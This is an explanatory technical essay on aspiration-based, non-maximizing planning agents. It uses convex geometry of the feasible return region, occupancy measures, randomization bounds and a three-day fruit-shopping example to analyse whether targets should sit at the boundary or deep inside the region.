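# Placing aspiration sets away from the boundary of the feasible return region

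## Aspiration sets and the region of achievable returns

An aspiration-based agent is a planning program whose task is specified as a target range. A user picks some measurable quantities, such as the apples in the kitchen, the pears and the money spent, and states where the expected changes in them should lie by the end of the task. The agent then works out how to act so that the expected changes fall within that range, without having to maximize any of them. In reinforcement learning and dynamic programming, by contrast, an agent usually receives a single number, the reward, at each step and looks for the behaviour with the largest expected sum of rewards.

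A request expressed as an aspiration set makes sense only if the set overlaps with the expected returns the agent can achieve. These returns form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, which is an interval for one quantity and usually a polygon for two. A user with any freedom in wording the task can therefore place the request at the boundary of this polytope or well inside it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) develops the theory for several quantities at once.

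### States, actions and Totals

The setting is a finite acyclic Markov decision process. It has a finite set of actions and a finite set of states, which are descriptions of the situation. One state is the starting state s₀, and the episode ends in any of the terminal states. For every non-terminal state s and action a, T(s,a)(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. "Acyclic" means that no state can come back once the agent has left it, so every episode ends after a limited number of steps and one can compute everything backwards from the end. A task with a deadline can be made acyclic by including the time in the state description, so that an empty kitchen on Monday and an empty kitchen on Tuesday are different states.

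In a small example, an agent has three days for shopping. Each day it buys one apple (A), buys one pear (B) or does nothing (N), and every purchase succeeds. The state needs to record only the day, so there are four states, one for each morning and one for the end. The example does not come from a published source, and every figure drawn from it follows from these rules by arithmetic.

An evaluation metric is a measured quantity whose change the agent adds up over an episode. The shopper has two, apples and pears. Dima and colleagues call the vector of changes in one step the Delta, f(s,a,s′). Buying an apple gives the Delta (1,0), buying a pear (0,1), and doing nothing (0,0). The sum of the Deltas along an episode of T steps is the Total:

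τ = f(s₀,a₁,s₁) + f(s₁,a₂,s₂) + … + f(s_{T−1},a_T,s_T).

Collecting two apples and then a pear gives a Total of (2,1). Delta and Total play the same formal role as reward and return in ordinary reinforcement learning, but their interpretation differs because more of a metric is not assumed to be better. Global mean temperature could be a metric just as well as the number of apples.

A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. It may have finite memory, so that today's choice can depend on an earlier purchase or on a coin the agent tossed at the start. A pure policy has neither memory nor randomness, so it always takes the same action in a given state. The shopper has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pure policies, but they lead to only ten different Totals because the order of purchases makes no difference. One pure policy leads to (3,0), and six lead to (1,1).

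Under a given policy π the Total is in general random, and its expectation is the value V^π(s₀). For a policy without memory, two equations determine it:

Q^π(s,a) = Σ T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + V^π(s′)), summed over successor states s′

V^π(s) = Σ π(s)(a) · Q^π(s,a), summed over actions a

with V^π = 0 in terminal states. These are the Bellman equations of dynamic programming, with vectors in place of single numbers. If the shopper picks among A, B and N at random with equal chances every day, each day contributes (1/3, 1/3) in expectation, and the expected Total is (1,1).

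### The feasible region

The feasible region of a state s, written V(s), is the set of all expected future Totals that some policy can achieve from s. The feasible region of an action, Q(s,a), is the set of those that remain possible if the agent takes a in s and chooses freely afterwards.

Both regions are convex, meaning that they contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points, because an agent can mix policies. Suppose one policy has the expected Total v and another has w. Before it starts, the agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p, remembers the result, and follows the first policy on heads and the second on tails. The expected Total of this procedure is p·v + (1−p)·w, which traces the segment from w to v as p goes from 0 to 1. The agent could achieve the same expected Total without memory. Dima and colleagues rely on a known result that every policy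 with memory has a memoryless counterpart that visits each state and takes each action there as often on average as the original, and therefore has the same expected Total.

The region is a polytope, meaning that it has flat faces and finitely many corners. For any weights on the metrics, including negative ones, maximizing the weighted sum of the expected Totals is an ordinary problem with a single reward. In a finite problem of this kind, some pure policy does at least as well as every other policy. The region therefore extends no further in any direction than the expected Totals of the pure policies, so it is their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. This hull is a polytope because there are finitely many pure policies.

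One can also build the regions backwards from the end of the episode. In a terminal state the region is the single point 0. Before that,

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + V(s′)), summed over successor states s′,

where adding two sets means adding every element of one to every element of the other. V(s) then consists of all probability-weighted mixtures of the regions Q(s,a).

On the shopper's last morning, the feasible region is the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). With two days left, its sides are twice as long, and on the first morning, with three days left, its corners are (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3). This largest triangle contains exactly the points (x,y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 3. Of the ten Totals that pure policies reach, three are corners, six lie on the sides between corners, and one, (1,1), lies inside. Each action on the first day has a smaller feasible triangle,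 with corners (1,0), (3,0) and (1,2) for buying an apple, (0,1), (2,1) and (0,3) for buying a pear, and (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2) for doing nothing.

In larger problems, the region's shape can be so complicated that describing it exactly is impractical. Dima and colleagues instead plan with a simplex inside the region (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three) whose corners are the expected Totals of a few chosen policies.

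### What it means to fulfil an aspiration

The aspiration set E₀ is a convex polytope of acceptable expected Totals, and a policy π fulfils it if V^π(s₀) lies in E₀. Such a policy exists if and only if E₀ intersects the feasible region V(s₀). The smallest possible aspiration set is a single point, which the policy's expected Total must equal.

Dima and colleagues give the example of an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any proportion, for at most one euro apiece. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c, the aspiration set is {(o,a,c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}. This definition sets no lower limit on the cost, so the feasible region has to supply one. The agent never combines the three numbers into one score, because the set already defines which trade-offs the user will accept. The agent may replace an apple with an orange, but it may not spend more than ten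 euros.

Aspirations can also concern probabilities. If a metric increases by 1 when the episode ends in a certain kind of state and doesn't change otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of ending in such a state. A user can therefore ask that each of several desirable events have a probability of at least α and each of several undesirable events a probability of at most β.

The guarantee holds only in expectation. A shopper with the aspiration (1.5, 0) fulfils it by buying one or two apples with equal probability, although no episode ends with one and a half apples. This is often good enough for an errand that recurs every week, because the deviations tend to cancel, but it is a much weaker guarantee for something that happens once. The guarantee also requires the agent's world model to have the correct transition probabilities.

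An aspiration does not by itself rule out maximization. With one metric, a user may ask for an expected Total of at least e, a form of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. The aspiration set is then the interval from e to the largest achievable value. This interval includes the upper end of the feasible region, so an agent that maximizes the expected Total also fulfils the aspiration.

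### Where the approach comes from

The idea grew out of SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, with volunteers from AI Safety Camp, the mentoring programme SPAR and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The project first tried a learning algorithm. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a forum post of October 2023, introduced agents that learn by trial to achieve a given expected return. They fell short in complex settings but showed promise in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns their payoffs from the results. The problems seemed to come more from the learning algorithms than from the aspirations, so Heitzig turned to planning with a known model of the world.

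*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the results of this second attempt in a series of forum posts, most of them from late April 2024. The early posts treat a single metric, first with a target value and then with a target interval. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches the extension to several metrics, with convex sets in place of intervals. The paper by Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver made this sketch precise later in 2024, and a slightly corrected version appeared on 25 February 2025.

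The motive for aspiration-based designs is distrust of objective functions. In *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, Bob Jacobs, Heitzig, Fischer and Dima argue that nobody may ever be able to give a very capable AI system an objective that is safe to maximize. People disagree about morals, and there may be no fact that would settle the disagreement. Even a sound objective might be hard to write in a form that a machine can evaluate, and checking that the system follows it might be infeasible. They therefore adopt the working hypothesis that no such system should maximize any function of the state or history of the world. They also want people to write the agent's decision rule instead of letting it emerge from training.

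SatisfIA illustrates the alternative with a climate-managing system whose task would be to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. A conventional designer might instead have the system maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP. The project connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A range is also a target, and whoever chooses its metrics may choose badly, so its advantage is limited. A flawed measure often tracks the real concern tolerably well under ordinary conditions but stops tracking it at the extremes. A maximizer heads for those extremes, while an agent with a moderate aspiration has no need to. There are also usually many policies that keep the outcome within the range, and the agent can choose among them by safety criteria.

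The introductory post describes this work as exploratory and without clear conclusions. Replying to a critic, Heitzig called the approach a potentially necessary ingredient for AI safety, but explicitly not a complete plan. He agreed that conflicts between different people's goals are a severe problem that the approach does not remove.

The forum lists no posts by Heitzig in the series after an appendix of 15 July 2024. An undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Jobst Heitzig*, describes a turn from "multi-criterion satisficing" to formalizing how AI might empower or disempower people. That turn led to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). The successor derives a measure of how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals. Its model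 of the world is again finite and acyclic, but there is no aspiration set. The agent maximizes the measure softly, giving higher probabilities to actions with better prospects while keeping the others possible. This is in slight tension with the working hypothesis of 2024, since the measure is a function of the state of the world.

In a 2026 comment, however, Heitzig still asks for hand-written decision rules. He describes a chatbot instructed to increase human power but explicitly not to maximize it. The underlying language model, Claude Opus 4.6, often failed to follow the second part and told people that it was maximizing. The corrected paper of February 2025 appears to remain the latest formal account of aspiration sets with several metrics.

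### Corner, side or middle

The user is almost entirely free to choose where to place the aspiration set. Given suitable reference policies, the guarantee of Dima and colleagues requires only that the set overlap the feasible region, so a set that touches the region at one corner qualifies just as one around its centre does.

The shopper could be given any of three requests, each a single point: (3,0), a corner of the triangle; (1.5, 1.5), the middle of the long side, where the agent has to buy something every day; or (1,1), well inside. An agent that wanted as many apples as possible would end up at (3,0), and one that wanted as much fruit as possible could end up at (1.5, 1.5), so an aspiration at either point can reproduce a maximizer's behaviour even though the task doesn't include maximizing anything. The requests also differ in which actions they permit on the first morning, since an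 action is permitted only if its smaller triangle contains the requested point. Only the apple triangle contains (3,0), only the apple and pear triangles contain (1.5, 1.5), and all three, including the one for doing nothing, contain (1,1).

This favours placing the aspiration set near the middle of the feasible region, and it fits the project's reasons for avoiding maximization. But an expected Total is an average, and a moderate average can come from extreme behaviour. The two metrics also count only fruit, so they don't limit what the agent does to the shop. And a household that needs three apples gets little from a shopper whose target is one apple and one pear. Should the aspiration set lie at a corner, on a side or near the middle of the region, and how much does that choice change the agent's behaviour?

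## Which policies reach the boundary and which reach the interior

An agent that reaches a boundary target pushes some quantity to its limit, but an agent that reaches an interior target doesn't have to choose at random, although this is commonly assumed. Dima and colleagues consider random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Moving the target inwards doesn't guarantee this randomness, so it may not by itself make an agent less extreme.

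### Every boundary policy maximizes something

Take any point v on the boundary of the feasible region V(s₀). By the supporting hyperplane theorem, a basic result of convex geometry, there are weights c = (c₁, …, c_d), not all zero, for which

c·v ≥ c·u for every u in V(s₀),

where c·v stands for the weighted sum c₁v₁ + … + c_d v_d. In two dimensions, this means that one can lay a ruler against the region at v so that the whole region stays on one side of it. A policy whose expected Total is v thus makes the weighted sum as large as any policy can. It is a maximizer, whether or not its designer thought of it as one.

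On the long side of the shopper's triangle, where x + y = 3, the weights are (1,1) and the shopper buys as much fruit as possible. On the bottom side, where y = 0, the weights are (0,−1) and the shopper buys as few pears as possible. A corner is optimal for many weightings at once, so a shopper at (3,0) maximizes both apples and total fruit, and minimizes pears. A shopper who never buys anything is at the corner (0,0) and is also a maximizer, with weights (−1,−1), so an agent on the boundary may be doing as little as possible.

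In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Their agents minimize long-run average costs, but the geometry is the same as for finite episodes. The achievable vectors form a convex polytope, and on each face of its boundary some weighted sum is smallest. The front usually gets the most attention, but it covers only part of this boundary. If the household wanted as many apples and pears as possible, the front would be the long side of the triangle, yet a target on either of the other two sides would also make the agent a maximizer.

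A policy whose return vector v lies in the interior of the region does not maximize the weighted sum of returns for any nonzero weight vector c = (c₁, …, c_d). For some small ε > 0, v + εc also lies in the region, so another policy achieves it, and its weighted sum exceeds that of v by ε(c₁² + … + c_d²).

Suppose the user adds money spent as a third metric and every piece of fruit costs one euro. The expected Totals then lie on a tilted triangle in three-dimensional space, and this triangle has no interior in the ordinary sense. Every policy also "maximizes" apples plus pears minus money, because this sum is always zero. The usual remedy is to ignore weights that give all policies the same score and to use the relative interior, which consists of the points that are interior within the plane containing the region. When the region has full dimension, the relative interior is the same as the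 ordinary interior.

The same reasoning applies to aspiration sets larger than a point. If a convex set E₀ touches the feasible region only on its boundary, the overlap lies within a single face, so all policies that fulfil the aspiration maximize the same weighted sum of the metrics. For example, a request for at least three pieces of fruit leaves the mix of apples and pears open, but every policy that fulfils it maximizes total fruit. If E₀ reaches into the relative interior, the agent can fulfil the aspiration without maximizing any weighted sum of the metrics.

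The common picture fits best at the corners. A vertex doesn't lie between any two other points of the region, and for some weights it is the only point that maximizes the weighted sum of returns. For any weights, some pure policy attains the maximum, so a pure policy must reach the vertex. This is the key step in Lemma 1 of Dima and colleagues, their version of the convex-hull result.

A randomized policy can reach a vertex only if every pure policy it mixes also reaches that vertex, because its expected Total is an average of theirs and a vertex can't be an average of other feasible points. The shopper can reach (3,0) only by buying an apple every day. If two stalls sold the same apples, however, it could toss a coin between them each morning and still reach (3,0), because the metrics don't measure which stall it uses.

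### Interior targets and full-support policies

A full-support policy gives every available action a positive probability in every state the agent can reach. The simplest example is choosing uniformly at random. A target lies in the relative interior of the feasible region if and only if some full-support policy attains it.

The proof replaces policies with their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ of a policy lists, for each state s and action a, the expected number of times that the agent takes a in s. In an acyclic problem this number is just a probability, since the agent never returns to s. Numbers μ(s,a) ≥ 0 form the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the agent leaves every non-terminal state as often as it enters it:

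Σ μ(s,a) = 1[s = s₀] + Σ μ(s′,a′) · T(s′,a′)(s),

where the first sum runs over the actions in s, the second over all state-action pairs, and 1[s = s₀] equals 1 for the starting state and 0 otherwise. These conditions are linear, so the occupancy measures form a polytope. One recovers the policy by division, π(s)(a) = μ(s,a) / Σ μ(s,b), with the sum over all actions b, and may choose freely in states that the agent never visits.

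The expected Total is linear in μ, because it is the sum of μ(s,a) times the average Delta from taking a in s. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) uses the same fact for a single reward to turn the search for an optimal policy into a linear programme. For the shopper, μ consists of nine probabilities, three for each day, and each day's three add up to 1. The polytope of occupancy measures is therefore six-dimensional, with 27 corners, one for each pure policy. The linear map takes it onto the two-dimensional triangle.

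Two facts complete the proof. The first is that, once unreachable states are removed, the relative interior of the polytope of occupancy measures consists of the strictly positive ones. A point μ lies in the relative interior of a convex set if, for every other point ν in the set, we can extend the segment from ν to μ slightly past μ without leaving the set. The points on this extension have the form μ + ε(μ − ν) with ε > 0. They still satisfy the linear equations, so they can leave the polytope only if an entry becomes negative. If all entries of μ are positive, a small enough ε prevents this. If μ(s,a) = 0 for some pair, we can take ν to be the occupancy measure of the uniformly random policy. Since ν(s,a) > 0, the entry at (s,a) is then negative for every ε > 0.

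Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of this for general state spaces. They show that two occupancy measures lie in the relative interior of the same face when each is at most a constant multiple of the other. In a finite model, this means that both are zero in the same places.

The second fact is that a linear map A sends the relative interior (ri) of any convex set C onto the relative interior of its image, so ri(AC) = A(ri C). This is Theorem 6.6 of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's textbook *Convex Analysis* (1970), and optpku documents a version for the proof checker Lean. A full-support policy has a strictly positive occupancy measure, so its expected Total lies in the relative interior of the feasible region. Conversely, every point of that relative interior is the image of some strictly positive μ, and dividing as above turns this μ into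 a full-support policy.

One can also construct such a policy directly. Suppose the shopper's target is (1.4, 1.4). The uniformly random policy has expected Total (1, 1), and the line from there through the target meets the long side at (1.5, 1.5), which the shopper reaches by buying an apple or a pear with equal probability each day. The target is four fifths of the way along this line, so the shopper gives the uniform policy a weight of 1/5 and the other policy 4/5. Each day the shopper then buys an apple with probability 7/15, buys a pear with probability 7/15 and does nothing with probability 1/15.

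Full support is a weak property near the boundary, though, because doing nothing remains possible but hardly ever happens. The expected number of days without a purchase is 3 − x − y whichever policy the shopper follows, which is 0.2 days at (1.4, 1.4) and only 0.02 at (1.49, 1.49).

An agent can reach the interior even while pursuing a maximum. Karwowski and colleagues study Boltzmann-rational policies, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/α), where Q*(s,a) is the highest expected return available after taking a in s, and α > 0 determines how loosely the agent maximizes. These probabilities are all positive, so the policy has full support. With a reward of 1 per apple and α = 0.2, a shopper buys an apple with a probability of about 98.7% each day, which gives an expected Total of roughly (2.96, 0.02). This point is inside the triangle, but the shopper behaves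 almost the same as at the corner (3,0), so knowing that a target is interior is of little use without knowing how far it is from the boundary.

### Deterministic policies inside, coin tosses on the sides

Every interior target has a full-support policy that attains it, but other policies, including deterministic ones, may attain it too. For example, a shopper who buys an apple on the first day, a pear on the second and nothing on the third always ends up with (1,1), the centre of the triangle.

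As Luo and Pappas point out, every vertex of the region of achievable vectors comes from a vertex of the polytope of occupancy measures, but the converse may fail. For example, when light falls on a cube along a diagonal between opposite corners, the shadow is a hexagon. Six of the cube's corners map to the corners of the hexagon, and the other two fall in the middle. In the same way, the map from occupancy measures to expected Totals can send a vertex of the polytope, and with it a deterministic policy, into the interior of the region.

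Such a policy still maximizes some reward function. A proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the fact that each vertex of the polytope of occupancy measures is the only maximizer of some reward function. For the shopper above, that function could give 1 for an apple on the first day, 1 for a pear on the second and 1 for doing nothing on the third. No weighted sum of apples and pears can express this reward, because it depends on the day. So an agent with an interior target is a non-maximizer only with respect to the chosen metrics.

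With three days, (1,1) is the only interior point that a deterministic policy reaches, and all other interior points require some random choice. With thirty days, deterministic policies reach 496 different Totals, of which 406 lie strictly inside the larger triangle. Any axis-parallel square with sides of length 1 inside this triangle contains at least one of these Totals, so an agent whose aspiration set is such a square never needs to randomize.

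In some models with infinitely many states, deterministic policies reach every achievable vector. This is the Feinberg-Piunovskiy theorem, the subject of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025). Its central condition is that the model be atomless, which roughly means that no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Variation in the state can then replace a coin flip. If the shopper read a perfectly precise thermometer every morning, it could buy an apple with any desired probability by buying one whenever the temperature was below a suitable threshold. This policy is deterministic because the same temperature always leads to the same action, but the purchases would look random to anyone who couldn't see the thermometer. So whether an agent counts as randomizing depends partly on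 what the description of the state includes.

Boundary targets may require randomness. Pure policies can reach (1,2) and (2,1), but not the midpoint (1.5, 1.5), because the agent can't buy half an apple. The agent can reach the midpoint on average, while still maximizing total fruit, by buying an apple on the first day and a pear on the third, and tossing a coin to choose between them on the second.

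Luo and Pappas prove a general result of this kind. Adjacent vertices of their polytope of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies that differ in just one state, and the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomizing in that state alone. Finding the right probability takes some care, because their agent can return to the state again and again. To obtain a mixture with weights b and 1 − b, it must follow the first policy there with probability

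α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1−b)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the long-run shares of time that the agent spends in this state under the two policies. If the first share is twice as large as the second, an equal mixture requires α = 2/3. In an acyclic problem the two policies agree on everything before the state in question, so the agent reaches it equally often under both, and α is simply b.

### How little randomness an interior target needs

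Most interior targets in a finite problem require some random choice, but this randomness need not make the agent's behaviour less extreme. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a polytope in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its vertices. Each vertex is reached by some deterministic maximizer, so an agent can fulfil any achievable aspiration by choosing at random among at most d + 1 maximizers at the start, with the corresponding weights, and following the chosen one to the end. For the target (1,1), the shopper could choose with equal probability between three apples, three pears and nothing. The expected Total is then at the centre of the triangle, but the shopper acts as a maximizer in every episode.

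For the same reason, Dima and colleagues can always find suitable reference policies for their planning method among pure policies, and d + 1 are enough. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extend the result on lotteries to a broad class of problems with infinitely many states, where d + 1 deterministic policies are again enough.

They also determine the smallest number of policies that such a lottery needs. This number is one more than the lowest dimension of any face that contains an occupancy measure with the required expected Total. For the shopper, (1, 1) takes one policy and (1.5, 1.5) takes two. The target (1.4, 1.4) takes three, because it doesn't lie on a line between any two of the ten Totals that pure policies reach.

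An agent can also skip the initial lottery and randomize in only a few states. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) counts the randomizations in a state as the number of actions with positive probability minus one, and sums this over all states. A pure policy has no randomizations, while the uniformly random shopper has six, two for each day. An agent never needs more than d randomizations to hit a target in d metrics.

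This follows from a counting argument in linear programming. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same argument in a related problem to show that randomizing in one state is enough. If the agent visits n non-terminal states, its occupancy measure must satisfy one equation for each state and d more for the target. Whenever such a system has a non-negative solution, it also has one with at most n + d positive entries. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, because the agent must take some action there, so at most d are left for additional actions. If the sparser solution visits fewer states, the equations for the unvisited states drop out and the same bound holds.

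Results like this are well known for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping other quantities within limits. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies one from Eitan Altman's 1999 book to trials that adjust how treatments are assigned as results come in. In this setting, some optimal policy needs no more random actions than there are constraints. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) summarizes a more specific result by Eugene Feinberg and Uriel Rothblum. With W constraints, some optimal policy chooses at random, at the start, among W + 1 deterministic policies, ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state.

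Very different policies can have the same expected Total. For the target (1.4, 1.4), the full-support policy constructed earlier chooses among all three actions every day. But the shopper could also always buy an apple on the first day and a pear on the second, and randomize only on the third, buying an apple with probability 0.4, buying a pear with probability 0.4 and doing nothing with probability 0.2. This policy has two randomizations, the most that two metrics can require, and is equivalent to a lottery over three deterministic policies that differ only on the third day.

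The bound doesn't grow with the length of the episode or the number of states. With two metrics and a million states, an agent could fulfil any achievable aspiration with a policy that is deterministic in all but two states. A planner might well produce such a policy by default, since the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, returns sparse solutions of this kind. Interior placement permits wide randomization but doesn't require it, so a designer who wants the agent to spread its choices has to build that into the decision rule.

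## How to measure distance from the boundary and choose a centre

The targets (1.4, 1.4) and (1.49, 1.49) both lie inside the shopper's triangle, but at (1.4, 1.4) the shopper has ten times as many days without a purchase on average. A designer who wants interior targets therefore needs to measure how far inside a target lies. Ordinary distance is a poor choice because it combines amounts of apples and pears, so it depends on the units used to count them. A ratio of distances along a single line does not depend on these units, but it must be measured from a central point.

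### Four kinds of centre

The simplest centre is the average of the vertices. The centre of mass is the average of all points in the region, where a piece of cardboard of the same shape would balance. The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. The analytic centre depends on the inequalities that describe the region, usually one for each side. Each inequality has a slack, the amount by which a point satisfies it, and the analytic centre is the point where the product of all the slacks is largest.

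For the shopper, the slacks are x, y and 3 − x − y. Their product is largest at (1, 1), which is also the average of the vertices and the centre of mass. The largest circle in the triangle touches all three sides and has a radius of about 0.88, so its centre, the Chebyshev centre, is at about (0.88, 0.88).

Centres that agree in a triangle can differ widely in a region that is almost a triangle. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shop runs out of apples before the shopper's third one. A shopper who always asks for apples then gets 2.99 on average, and the region has four corners, (0,0), (2.99,0), (2,1) and (0,3), but only about 0.1% less area than the triangle. The average of the vertices moves to (1.25, 1), because two corners now lie towards the apple end. The analytic centre moves the other way, because the long side has become two nearly parallel sides and the product includes a slack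 for each. The table gives all positions in whole apples and pears.

| Centre | Original triangle | Third apple may be missing | Pears counted in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the vertices | (1, 1) | (1.25, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Centre of mass | (1, 1) | (1.00, 1.00) | (1, 1) |
| Chebyshev centre | (0.88, 0.88) | (0.88, 0.88) | (1.49, 0.015) |
| Analytic centre | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 1) |

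The centre of mass is the only one of the four that stays fixed, or very nearly fixed, in both variations. But it is hard to compute for a complicated polytope in many dimensions, whereas a single linear programme finds the Chebyshev centre. For a simplex, the centre of mass is easy to compute because it is the average of the vertices.

Dima and colleagues use the average of the vertices and say that the other three centres would also work. The earlier sketch in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* uses the centre of mass. In both versions, the planner needs a centre to shift aspiration sets from one step to the next, but the user can still put the first set anywhere.

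### Depth along a ray

Let c be the chosen centre and e the target. The ray from c through e leaves the region at some boundary point b, and

e = (1−g)c + gb

for exactly one g between 0 and 1. The depth of e is 1 − g. It is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and 1/2 halfway between them.

One can compute the depth without finding b. Every slack changes linearly along the ray, and the ray leaves the region where the first slack reaches zero. The depth is therefore the smallest of the ratios

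(slack of inequality i at e) / (slack of inequality i at c),

taken over all the inequalities. At (1, 1) the shopper's three slacks all equal 1, so the depth of a target (x, y), measured from there, is the smallest of x, y and 3 − x − y. These are the expected numbers of days on which the shopper buys an apple, buys a pear or does nothing. A depth of 0.2, as at (1.4, 1.4), thus means that the shopper takes its rarest action on 0.2 days per episode. The Boltzmann-rational shopper who ended up at about (2.96, 0.02) has a depth of only 0.02.

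Depth also limits how much moderate behaviour a target allows. Suppose the expected Total of some base policy, such as uniformly random choice, is c. The depth of e is the largest weight that this policy can have in any mixture with expected Total e. The remaining weight goes to a maximizer that reaches b. For (1.4, 1.4), the weights are one fifth and four fifths, as in the construction above. The agent need not use such a mixture, so a large depth makes moderate behaviour possible but does not guarantee it.

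A depth means little unless the reader knows the centre it was measured from. The targets (0.2, 0.2) and (1.4, 1.4) both have a depth of 0.2 when measured from (1, 1), but their depths are 0.23 and 0.16 when measured from the Chebyshev centre.

*Symmetry Points of a Convex Set* (2004) studies a measure that needs no centre, which goes back to the mathematician Hermann Minkowski. For a point e in a region V, it is

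sym(e,V) = the largest α ≥ 0 such that e + α(e−v) is in V for every v in V.

In other words, one can start from any achievable point v, move straight to e, and continue in the same direction for α times that distance without leaving the region. The value is 0 on the boundary and never exceeds 1. In the shopper's triangle it equals t/(3−t), where t is the depth measured from (1, 1). It is 1/2 at (1, 1), the highest value in the triangle, and 1/14 at (1.4, 1.4). In a region that is symmetric about its centre, such as a rectangle, it equals (1−g)/(1+g). Depth and symmetry rank targets in the same order in both cases, but their rankings can differ in less regular regions.

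The symmetry value also measures how far an agent is from maximizing. Any flat cut through a point with symmetry α leaves at least α^d/(1+α^d) of the region's volume on each side, where d is the number of metrics. For (1, 1) this bound is one fifth, so whatever weights a designer gives to apples and pears, at least a fifth of the achievable expected Totals have a higher weighted sum than (1, 1) and at least a fifth have a lower one.

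If the centre of mass is too hard to compute, a point with the greatest possible symmetry could reasonably serve as the centre c instead. Its symmetry is at least 1/d, and for a region described by m inequalities one can find it by solving m + 1 linear programmes.

### Changing the units

Suppose the household counts pears in hundredths. The corners of the triangle become (0,0), (3,0) and (0,300), and the largest circle inside it sits at the wide end, against the apple axis, with its centre at 1.49 apples and 1.49 hundredths of a pear. A household that took this for a moderate request would receive about one pear in 67 episodes, only because it had changed its units. In the original triangle, this point is almost on a side, with a depth of 0.015 measured from (1, 1). The centre of mass stays at one apple and 100 hundredths of a pear, or one whole pear.

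A change of units is an affine transformation, a linear map possibly followed by a shift. It preserves averages and the ratios of distances along a line, so the average of the vertices and the centre of mass move with the region, and depth stays the same as long as the centre moves this way. The analytic centre also moves with the region, because new units at most multiply each slack by a constant, which doesn't change where the product of the slacks is largest. The Chebyshev centre doesn't, because the transformation can turn a ball into an ellipsoid. Using the largest-volume ellipsoid inside the region instead of the largest ball fixes this. In the shopper's triangle, the centre of this ellipsoid is (1, 1).

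Every rule that doesn't depend on units or on the choice of coordinates must give (1, 1) here. Some affine transformation moves each corner of the triangle to the next, and (1, 1) is the only point it leaves in place.

Affine transformations also include recombining the metrics. A designer might record apples and total fruit instead of apples and pears. This carries the same information, but the Chebyshev centre moves to 0.88 apples and 1.24 pears.

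Dima and colleagues state that their approach is invariant under affine transformations, with two exceptions. The algorithm that searches for reference policies uses angles, so it is invariant only under orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections. Certain safety criteria, such as the total variance, depend on the units. Replacing the average of the vertices with the Chebyshev centre would make the way the planner shifts aspiration sets a third exception, but the agent would still fulfil its aspiration.

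Changing the units can also affect placement, because the search may then find different reference policies and hence a different reference simplex. The same target can be near the middle of one simplex and near the edge of another, so a designer should settle the units before running the search.

### Why most of the region is shallow

The points with a depth of at least δ form a copy of the region, shrunk towards c by the factor 1 − δ. With d metrics, this copy has (1−δ)^d of the original volume. For δ = 0.1, that is 81% of the volume with two metrics, 35% with ten and 0.5% with fifty. The lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* give the general bound (1−δ)^d ≤ e^(−δd), so for any fixed δ > 0 the copy's share of the volume falls towards zero as d grows. A point drawn uniformly from the region has an average depth of 1/(d+1), which is a third for two metrics and about 2% for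 fifty.

Nobody draws requests at random, so we can't use these figures to predict how deep a sensible request will be. But something similar happens when a user chooses the target for each metric separately. Suppose fifty metrics can vary independently between 0 and 1, and c is 1/2 in each. The depth then depends only on the metric whose target is furthest from 1/2. A target of 0.5 in 49 metrics and 0.99 in the last has a depth of 0.02. If the user picked all fifty numbers uniformly at random, the chance that all of them would lie between 0.05 and 0.95 is again 0.5%. With many metrics, it is therefore unsafe to assume that a reasonable-looking target is deep.

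### Placing a whole set

An aspiration set can have a central midpoint and still permit extreme policies if it extends close to the boundary. A square centred on (1, 1), with sides of length 0.5 parallel to the axes, lies well inside the triangle. Its least deep point is the corner (1.25, 1.25), which has a depth of 0.5. For any aspiration polytope inside the region, it is enough to check the corners, because the lowest depth always occurs at one of them.

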